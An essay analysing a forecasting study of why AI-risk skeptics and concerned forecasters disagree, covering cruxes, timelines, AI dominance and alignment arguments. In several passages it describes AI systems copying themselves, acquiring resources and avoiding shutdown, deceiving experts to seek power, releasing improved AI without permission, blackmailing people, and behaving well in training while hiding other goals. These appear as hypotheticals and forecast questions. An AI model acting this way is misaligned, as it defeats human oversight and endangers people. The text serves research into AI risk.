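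The question about alignment researchers widened the gap more than any other. It was whether three of five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates. The median pair on this question was Riley, who put catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion (the study gave participants aliases). Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would move to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it did not. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way.

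Combining their odds gives about a 5% chance that the researchers will halve their estimates, so Riley will probably become more worried. The expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 33. But using Riley's own probability of 20%, the expected gap stays at 30. It widens only because Claire doubts that the researchers will change their minds, even though Claire considers the answer to their question irrelevant. If the researchers did halve their estimates, the gap would also halve.

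The expected change in the gap therefore understates how much good news about alignment could change it. But these questions would be poor tests of who is right, because their answers depend on the opinions of people whom only one camp trusts, and because both camps expect most of the questions to resolve negatively. Alignment questions did not divide the camps more usefully than capability questions did.

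The most informative question for each camp was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For skeptics, these experts were superforecasters. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would be 1% if the median superforecaster put it at 5% or more in 2030, and 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would have good evidence for changing their minds, and were not planning to copy their peers. The question does not specify what that evidence would be.

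The skeptics' other leading question was about lethal technology. Many of them thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is hard, so a technology that could do it would raise their estimate of the risk about fourfold. It would not change the concerned forecasters' estimate. The skeptics were unsure mostly about catastrophe and the concerned forecasters mostly about misalignment, so evidence that resolves one group's doubts may not affect the other's.

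### An AI that can copy itself

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can effectively plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. The evaluator would have to show this in real conditions or a close simulation. In the hour-long version, the median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. One of the study's two versions of this question narrowed the gap most for 49 of the 121 pairs.

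Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the median pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a combined estimate of about 22%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
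| If no evaluator does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study reports that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Averaging the two gaps in the table, with weights of 22% and 78%, gives about 21.7 points. On either calculation, the best question in the study reduces the expected gap by about one point.

Even that narrowing depends on whose probability is right. The expected gap falls to about 20.9 points at Blake's 15% but does not change at Yael's 31.5%. The gap narrows in the likely case that evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 points, Blake's hardly moves, and the gap grows by a third.

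Blake is not typical of the skeptics here. If an evaluator found these abilities, the median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.10% to 1%, a bigger change than any of the capability questions in the first table would produce. The median concerned estimate would be 25%, so the ratio between the camps would fall from about 250 to 25, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change. The skeptics doubted arguments about what AI might do, but said they would count a demonstration as evidence.

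The skeptics also thought a demonstration very unlikely. When the organisers recalculated the skeptics' value of information for this question using the concerned participants' probability that the finding would occur, it was about 120 times larger. If the concerned participants are right about what AI will do by 2030, the skeptics will learn far more from this question than they expect. For the median skeptic, the coding and mathematics questions still had zero value of information after the same recalculation.

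Concerned forecasters disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would become more worried because it would suggest that powerful AI was close, while others would become less worried because it would show that evaluators could catch a dangerous ability early. One skeptic, James, thought a model might only barely pass the test and that the news would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

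### How reliable are the answers?

With 11 people in each camp, one or two unusual participants can change a median. To test how much the rankings depended on chance, the organisers drew many random groups of 11 from each camp's answers, in which the same person could appear more than once, and ranked the questions again each time. Few rankings were stable. Among the concerned, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top in almost every draw. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters beat any given rival in about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly noise. It is therefore safer to conclude that coding and mathematics mattered little to skeptics than to say which of the low-ranked questions mattered least.

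Ten minutes is also a short time to imagine the world of 2030, and answers could shift when questions were repeated. The median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe after a positive finding on the replication question was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the hour-long version.

Another repeated question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe, if this happened, at 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster could show that AI is dangerous or frighten governments into acting, and participants disagreed about which mattered more.

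People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants expected policy changes to change their estimates little. Their median estimate would be 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, and 22.9% if it did not. Yet during the study's eight weeks, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing political attention to AI as a reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, a much larger change than the group had predicted for actual laws.

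The conditional forecasts also combine two kinds of reasoning. A strict AI law may reduce the risk, but its passage may also be a sign that something alarming has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took both into account. The forecasts therefore measure how worried someone would be in a world where the event had occurred, not whether the event itself is good or bad.

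The organisers also did not ask how forecasts would change if several surprises came together. We cannot add up the effects of the separate questions, because if AI can replicate itself, it is also more likely to be able to write better AI. Several results in the same direction could move people much further than one, or could just give them the same information again.

The study's definition of catastrophe may have affected which cruxes it found. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study otherwise shared the concerned participants' views but thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. A study that asked about permanent loss of human control might have found different cruxes.

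### Which of the events have happened?

Most of the questions had a 2030 deadline, and by December 2026 one of the six capability events in the first table had clearly occurred. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the Hilbert problems still open in 2023, one of the unsolved Millennium Problems, or the Collatz conjecture. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

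Under the question's terms, an AI was responsible for a solution if prompting it had produced the key pieces. Alpöge has described guiding the approach at first but falling far behind Claude near the end, which fits those terms. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy was responsible for the formal verdict.

The skeptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned forecasters 10%, so the result favours the skeptics' forecasting by two to one. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, benchmark results had favoured the experts, who were the more worried group. An observer who trusted both camps equally beforehand and thought there was a 20% chance that accuracy in forecasting AI progress carries over to forecasting extinction would now give the skeptics' extinction forecasts 53% of the weight.

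By their own forecasts, neither camp should change its estimate of catastrophe much. The median skeptic had put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant had put it at 20% if AI did and 23.8% if it did not, so the concerned group had treated what became one of the most impressive feats of AI so far as, if anything, mildly reassuring. The organisers did not collect detailed reasons for the quick forecasts, and a difference that small among 11 people may be noise.

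The other capability questions are harder to settle. METR's longest time horizons are for a 50% success rate, well short of writing 10,000 lines of code "reliably" and without bugs. Anthropic's research has sped up because its staff use AI, but the question about AI that writes better AI requires the system to act without being asked and to release the result without permission.

According to Alexander, AI systems already match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the study's contest between an AI and ten superforecasters takes place in 2030. The survey of superforecasters' views on extinction is also due that year, so the skeptics' most informative question has no answer yet.

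New regulation has not gone far enough to settle the policy questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. For its own 2026 survey, the institute decided that this did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. The suspension also doesn't require testing before deployment, which was the subject of one of the 2023 questions. It could count as one of the twelve proposed policies, since those include export controls on advanced models. The quick question required four of the twelve, and the longer version required five.

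The replication question remains the most important one to watch. It asks whether an evaluator will find, by 31 December 2030, that a model can copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown. METR's reports of October and November 2026 don't answer it, because they measured how much AI speeds up research and how long a task it can finish. The median concerned participant said their estimate would be 22.8% if no evaluator reaches that conclusion by the deadline.

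## Is the disagreement about timelines after all?

The thesis relies heavily on one finding from the 2023 study, that both camps thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to exist by 2100. But an AI that outperforms people at most mental work could still be under human control. The concerned participants mainly feared AI that people can no longer control, and the two camps' estimates of when AI might have that much power differed by four centuries.

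Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which the organisers took to mean that they thought this change was less than 50% likely ever to happen.

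If dominance is the event that matters, the camps do disagree about when it will arrive. Benchmark scores and time horizons might then be evidence about their disagreement over extinction.

### The same risk, later?

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included AI causing extinction, whether through human misuse, the AI's own intention or an accident; the world's population falling by half; and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10. These are the median answers.

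| Chance of a severe outcome from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30% because each row is the median of separate answers. But the camps' totals for the whole millennium are close, and they differ mainly in when they expect the trouble. James, a skeptic, told a concerned participant that he would see the risk very differently if they were discussing the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected superintelligent AI to take longer to build than the concerned participants thought, then to take time to become misaligned, and then to need a long time to kill everyone.

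This is good evidence that timing matters, but the totals combine very different outcomes. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction before 2100 at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%. The figures were 3% and 0.01% for accidental extinction, and 0.5% and 0.03% for extinction through human misuse of AI. But the skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned, 4% against 2%, that misuse of AI would make life much worse for most people.

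If we add up the medians, extinction makes up about 44% of the concerned participants' severe outcomes before 2100 and less than 1% of the skeptics'. If those shares held for the whole millennium, the skeptics' 30% would include about a 0.2% chance of extinction and the concerned participants' 40% about an 18% chance, a 75-fold difference. The skeptics' share would probably rise in later centuries as AI became more capable, but it would have to reach about 60% for the two camps to agree about extinction. The similar totals show that both camps see a substantial chance of AI eventually doing serious harm, but not that the skeptics share the concerned participants' view of extinction and only expect it later.

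### Why the skeptics expect a long delay

Rosenberg and colleagues asked why someone who expects powerful AI this century would also expect people to stay in charge until 2450. They looked through the skeptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls.

One answer was that the last few tasks take longest. A self-driving car can handle nearly every situation on the road and still need a person for the rest. Similarly, an AI that does more than 95% of mental work may leave a "long tail" of important jobs that only people can do. Two skeptics also doubted that AI could learn everything it needed from text, and said they would change their minds if it could learn from sight, touch and other senses as people do.

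Another answer was robotics. The skeptics cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that some hard mental tasks are easier for machines than physical skills that a small child has. They thought an AI would need those skills to control resources in the physical world. Ash, who knew how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted that AI could cause extinction without enormous advances in robotics.

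The skeptics also thought people would be slow to use what developers build. New technology often takes decades to displace old technology, and some powerful AI might cost too much to run, or people might collectively decide to hold it back. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 developers would have built powerful AI that was not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Quentin, a concerned participant, thought the delay in bringing AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting point.

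The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up AI research, the same feedback loop that the AI Futures Project models, and that many copies of an AI researcher would cost less than human staff. Remaining tasks that would take human researchers decades might then take only a few years. They also thought that a dangerous AI would not need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do most of what it needed through computer systems.

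Expectations about the speed of progress also affect how dangerous each camp thinks dominance would be. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, the concerned participant Stella mentioned that if progress is smooth, no single AI will be far ahead of the others. Many near-superintelligent systems with different interests might then protect the existing order, because each would lose if one of them seized power. So a disagreement about speed can be about both when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe.

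### What changes if arrival means dominance

The three-factor formula doesn't specify how capable AI must be to count as having arrived. Earlier, when arrival meant powerful AI, the arrival factor explained none of the 167-fold gap between the camps' estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The organisers didn't collect probabilities for dominance by 2100, so the table uses illustrative values of 10% for the skeptics and 80% for the concerned.

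| | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dominance by 2100 (illustrative) | 10% | 80% | 8 | 0.90 | 41% |
| Catastrophe, given dominance (implied) | 1.2% | 25% | 21 | 1.32 | 59% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 2.22 | 100% |

The illustrative values of 10% and 80% are roughly what the median dates imply. If dominance has the same chance of beginning every year and a 50% chance of having begun by 2450, it has about a 12% chance of beginning by 2100. The same calculation with the concerned participants' date of 2045 gives 91%. Using 12% and 91% instead leaves arrival's share of the gap at about 40%.

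The share of the gap that arrival explains depends strongly on the probability the skeptics give to dominance by 2100. Arrival would explain 19% of the gap if that probability were 30%, and 64% if it were 3%. For arrival to explain the whole gap, the probability would have to be about 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a median date of 2450.

This change makes capability evidence more important. Proof that powerful AI will arrive would barely change the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe, but proof that AI will dominate by 2100 could raise it tenfold, to 1.2%, and would cut the ratio between the two camps' estimates from 167 to 21. The thesis that capability proxies have little bearing on the disagreement is therefore strong if arrival means powerful AI, but considerably weaker if it means dominance.

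Dominance is a poor definition of arrival, however, because it already includes some of what the other two factors are supposed to measure. AI could surpass people at everything and still not dominate, if developers gave it the goals they intended or people kept it under control. Several skeptics thought AI might remain a tool, as the internet has, or act independently but be kept in check by human institutions or other AI systems. Such a skeptic could agree with the concerned about every future benchmark score and still answer "never". Some of the 41% is therefore disagreement about alignment and control, which no amount of capability evidence would resolve.

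The calculation also assumes that AI must dominate before it can cause a catastrophe. The skeptics' median estimate for extinction through human misuse, 0.03%, is as large as their estimates for the other two routes to extinction combined. People could misuse AI to kill everyone long before AI became dominant, so the skeptics' risk depends less on dominance than the table suggests.

Rosenberg and colleagues' question about economic growth gives a rough check on whether the two camps disagree about timelines. They asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070, which most people would take as a sign that AI had become extraordinarily capable. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The lowest estimate among the concerned participants was 15% and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2%, so the two camps' ranges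 did not overlap.

If timing were the main source of the disagreement, learning the answer to this question should narrow the gap between the camps. The organisers calculated that it would widen the gap for the median pair by about 5%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The eight included six of the 11 concerned participants. Some participants argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI. Growth is therefore an imperfect proxy for dominance, but this question is still the study's clearest case of a large disagreement about AI's future effects whose resolution would not settle the disagreement about risk.

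### Which evidence would test the later stretch?

The argument that powerful AI would lead to dominance depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research, as the concerned expect. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey on this question. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast a threefold acceleration in AI progress, and then to say how their forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain results by 2027.

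The pilot measured progress by effective compute. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

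With that condition, the gap between the medians shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. Defenders of capability proxies would hope for this kind of result, but it depends on the kind of test. Both groups thought a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would tell them little, because many already expected models to reach that score by 2027. One participant pointed out that the benchmark leaves out novelty and open-ended planning.

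The pilot also included four extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When the organisers told participants to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the experts' forecasts remained at least roughly 36 times the superforecasters'. As in the 2023 study, participants who agreed about a capability still disagreed about its effects.

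Defenders of the timeline explanation can reasonably reply that some of the remaining gap may still be about capability. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence, but the superforecasters were split on whether it would. The superforecasters also gave other reasons for their low forecasts, though, including physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene.

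The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also do not represent AI researchers in general, since the organisers chose them for research or forecasting experience with AI, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

Data from AI companies now give some idea of how close the pilot's condition is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs for problems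 to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Applying METR's kind of success curve to the four figures for March and October implies that in October agents finished tasks of about two and a half hours half the time, and that this length had doubled about twice in seven months. A month of work is about 160 hours, or six more doublings, which agents would reach around the middle of 2028 at that pace. If the starting point is instead the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured on checkable tasks, they would reach it in only nine months. Both dates are rough. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could account for some of the improvement. Finishing half of a set of tasks is also easier than doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects, as the pilot required.

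Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe agents that do more and more of the work but have weaker judgment than people. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra. They also said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for a later model, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

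The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That falls short of the pilot's threshold, which for a two-year period starting in January 2027 requires an average of three times the old rate. If the rate climbed steadily from 1.9, it would have to pass four times the old rate by the end of 2028. One company's benchmark gains are also a different measure from effective compute. The pilot's main question will have an answer in about two years, which is unusual for a question that bears on dominance.

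### Slow institutions

Some researchers think that even a large acceleration inside AI companies would change the rest of the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They accepted that it would have large effects, but argued that organisations take time to adopt any new technology, and that adoption lags invention by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

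In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a period of much more capable models. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They criticise people who stop at pointing out such obstacles, and ask which ones society could safely remove.

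Benchmark scores can't test this position, because Kapoor and colleagues also expect the scores to rise. Evidence that could test it includes how quickly hospitals, courts and factories change the way they work, and whether the economy-wide events in the pilot happen. Doubling the world's energy use in a year, for example, would require people or machines to build an enormous number of power stations, which better software alone could not do.

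Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They measure this gap by having agents attempt long, messy projects, including research of their own. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

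The position is weakest inside the AI companies, where organisations have changed quickly. The value of a median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month, according to EconoTimes. When asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher there said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. The feedback loop that concerned people describe needs only a few companies to adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it.

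Slow institutions would matter more at the next step, when an AI that outperforms every researcher would need factories, weapons or political influence to dominate people. Kapoor and colleagues' view supports the skeptics on this step, but the concerned reply that an AI could get those things by manipulating people or breaking into computer systems, without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and its success would depend partly on how well people defend themselves. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into that defence. They treat alignment as one protection among many, and argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected.

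## Can capability results say anything about misalignment or catastrophe?

If a capability result affects only someone's probability of arrival, P(A), it can multiply their catastrophe estimate by at most 1/P(A). That condition is too strict, because how fast AI improves, what kind of training improved it and what it can now do may also affect the chance that it is misaligned, or that people could stop it if it were. Some of these effects raise the estimate and others lower it.

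### Less time for safety work

If powerful AI arrives early, researchers have fewer years to work out how to make it do what people intend, so misalignment should be more likely. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of misalignment at 50% if powerful AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. The overall chance is an average, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(M|A) = P(early|A) × 0.5 + P(late|A) × 0.3

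A concerned forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if advanced AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. With a 40% chance of early arrival, the forecaster's overall estimate is 38%. If strong benchmark results raise the chance of early arrival to 80%, the estimate rises to 46%. A skeptic whose corresponding figures are 2% and 1.5% would go from 1.7% to 1.9%. Both estimates rise, but the concerned forecaster's goes from 22 times the skeptic's to 24 times.

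Even if early arrival were certain, the concerned forecaster's estimate would rise only to 50%, 1.3 times the starting figure. Xander, a real participant from the concerned camp in the 2023 study, gave an answer of about this size, starting from 35% and adding ten percentage points for shorter timelines if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

Capability results could close the gap through this route only if the skeptic's optimism depended on having plenty of time. For example, a skeptic might put misalignment at 30% if AI arrives early and 0.5% if it arrives late, with only a 4% chance of early arrival. The skeptic's overall figure would also be 1.7%. If the chance of early arrival rose to 80%, that figure would rise to 24%, about half the concerned forecaster's.

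Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether yearly corporate investment in AI would fall by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, a question that helps show how common such skeptics are. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if investment fell that far and about 26% if it did not. The median skeptic put it at 0.05% and 0.11%. Both camps thought a slowdown would cut the risk by more than half, so the ratio between their estimates would hardly change.

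The two camps may have had different reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues think a slump would make skeptics more confident that seriously dangerous AI will not arrive before 2100, which is a reason about timing. The concerned camp may have been thinking of the extra years for safety work, but the organisers collected few explanations for quick forecasts like this one.

### Does rapid growth mean danger or control?

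Some people think rapid progress would be a good sign. In the 2023 study, ten participants said a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Some participants interpreted such growth very differently from others. The starting estimates for Vincent and Stella follow from their other answers.

| Participant | Camp | Chance of such growth | Catastrophe estimate before | Estimate if the growth happens |
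|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | Concerned | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Stella | Concerned | 52% | 10% | 1% |
| Ash | Skeptic | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Dean | Skeptic | 11% | 1% | 0.7% |

Vincent thought economically useful AI and world-ending AI have a lot in common. New systems take a long time to spread through an economy, so by the time growth reached 15% the technology might already be very dangerous.

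Stella had noticed that the question did not count production by AI outside human control, so growth of 15% would mean that people had learned to control AI powerful enough to cause it. A catastrophe would then require a later system to defeat control methods that had worked on earlier systems, even though those earlier systems could help improve the methods. Stella and Vincent were both in the concerned camp, and their estimates differed by a factor of three, but they would differ by a factor of 60 after the same economic news.

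Some of this disagreement comes from the wording, and a question that counted all production would remove Stella's main reason. Xander had a different reason, that a year of such growth would almost certainly mean superintelligent AI existed and had not killed everyone during that year. Xander's estimate would then fall to about 25%. Flint, a skeptic, saw no link, because extinction would come from serious misalignment and growth would not show whether AI was misaligned.

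### Human text or trial and error

Developers can give AI the same ability in different ways. A language model learns first by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward during trial and error. The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon had learned only from its score, without any text about the purpose of a race.

One skeptic in the 2023 study expected advanced AI to have fairly human values because developers would train it on human material and build it from earlier systems trained the same way. But Stella argued that a model can imitate people without thinking as they do. People do not usually predict an animal's behaviour by simulating its mind, and a model that predicts people may behave very differently from them in an unfamiliar situation.

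In the classic story of AI doom, a machine turns the world into paper clips because its goal has no upper limit. Eve, another skeptic, relayed a response from Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov argued that engineers in practice set limited goals, such as making a lot of paper clips in a short time on a fixed budget, so extreme plans bring no added benefit. Such a machine might steal, evade taxes or injure its workers, but it would have no reason to end the world. Wesley, a concerned participant, replied with a mathematical result showing that agents with limited goals can also tend to seek power. He added that *Homo sapiens* had displaced other human species without needing unlimited goals.

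If the training method matters this much, a benchmark score leaves out important evidence because it does not show how the model was trained. Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics fits a growing role for reinforcement learning, since computers can check answers in those fields. That trend would be worrying if reinforcement learning produces strange goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this as a real concern, but a less serious one in AI of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds something stronger.

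Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect. A moderator asked the skeptic Blake whether it would matter if developers built general AI in 2050 by training agents to maximise reward. Blake said it would not, without knowing more details.

### Knowing human values and pursuing them

The best-known argument that a capability is good news for alignment is based on how well language models understand what people want. Older warnings about AI often featured a machine that takes instructions too literally. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined a person who wanted their mother to be safe but wished for her to be farther from the centre of a building. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. People's wishes have more unstated conditions than anyone could write down.

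Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, notes that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, generally does what a user means and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He separates two problems. The first is specifying human values, which means obtaining something people can consult that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is making an AI pursue the outcomes that get high ratings. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues used to describe both as hard, and that because GPT-4 comes close to solving the first, they should now think alignment is easier than they did. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

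Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because a complicated target is harder to place in an AI's preferences than a simple one, even if the AI can describe it perfectly. Their institute's 2017 research agenda used contraception to illustrate the difference between understanding a goal and sharing it. People understand that evolution made sex pleasant because it leads to children, but learning this does not make them want to give up contraceptives.

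Other commenters argued over whether GPT-4 had made the target simpler. One suggested that a short program could now ask GPT-4 what is good. Another answered that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A third objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow all its reasoning at full speed.

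The order in which abilities arrived may be stronger evidence than the ability itself. One commenter pointed out that AI learned to understand human concepts long before superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky had expected the two to arrive at about the same time. Researchers can use the years in between, for example by making systems reason in sentences that people can read. Yudkowsky called this a small reason for optimism, but thought the success of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how a neural network arrives at its answers. He therefore accepts that the way AI gained its abilities is evidence about alignment, but thinks it is unfavorable on balance.

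How much Barnett's evidence should change someone's estimate of misalignment depends on how hard they already thought each part of the problem was. Suppose alignment requires both specifying values and making AI pursue them. Someone who gave the first a 30% chance of success and the second a 40% chance would put misalignment at 88%. If GPT-4 persuaded them to raise the first to 90%, their estimate of misalignment would fall to 64%. Someone who had always put the first at 99% and the second at 40% would have started at about 60% and stayed there. The argument over what Yudkowsky and Soares meant years ago is largely about which of these two people's initial views was closer to theirs.

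### Planning and deception

A misaligned AI would have to be able to plan or deceive to be much more than a nuisance. But P(M|A) already assumes that very capable AI exists, and an AI that outperformed people at more than 95% of mental work could almost certainly do both. For anyone who already accepts this, a test showing that a model can plan or deceive is evidence that powerful AI may be closer, but not that it is more likely to be dangerously misaligned.

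Dean, a skeptic, thought that AI short of superintelligence would be bad at deceiving people and would get caught. Dean also thought that deception uses up resources, so a deceptive system would tend to perform worse than an honest one. If so, ordinary training for good performance would favour honesty. Researchers could test this by measuring how much worse a model does at a task when it also has to hide something, and whether that gap shrinks in stronger models.

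Participants in the 2023 study forecast whether a leading model would show power-seeking behaviour by 2030, through sustained deception of human experts. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.22% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant gave it a 15% chance, and would be slightly less worried if it happened, putting catastrophe at 18% rather than 21%. The concerned estimate would then be about 80 times the skeptical one, down from about 210 times. But because both thought the event unlikely, they could expect the forecast to narrow their disagreement by less than half a percent.

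The participants came closest to agreeing about an AI that writes better software for creating AI without being asked and then releases it without permission. All eight concerned participants who answered said this would worry them more, as did nine of the ten skeptics. The median skeptic's estimate would double. But the skeptics' median was the same whether or not AI learned to write long programs without bugs. This suggests the skeptics were worried about an AI acting on its own rather than its skill at coding.

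### AI that does alignment research

Capable AI could also make alignment easier by doing some of the work. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people should be able to judge the behaviour of an AI slightly smarter than they are and train it accordingly. That AI could then help them align a smarter one, and so on.

A commenter objected that by this reasoning GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could supervise GPT-4 through a chain of increasingly large models. In similar experiments, researchers had trained strong models on the judgments of weaker ones. According to the commenter, adding intermediate models helped with chess puzzles but not at all with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The commenter thought the chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what better-informed people would want, but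 doubted that GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough to do so.

AI's help with alignment research has to be compared with its help with capability research. Suppose that, at today's pace, powerful AI is 12 years of work away and alignment also needs 12 years of work. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, both still finish at the same time, in four years. If it makes capability research three times as fast but alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, half the alignment work will be done when powerful AI arrives.

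The second case looks closer to the truth so far. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for much of alignment research. In METR's November 2026 report, the task most like safety research was designing an evaluation, and no model did it well enough to be useful. A forecasting question about how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research would test misalignment better than a benchmark score.

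Solving a few specific problems might be enough to avoid catastrophe. Wesley attributed 95% of their worry to two of them. One is how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot check. The other is how to prevent an AI from behaving well in training while having other goals. Wesley expected things to be fine if researchers solved both, and gave roughly even odds of that if they solved neither.

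### Stronger systems and no disaster

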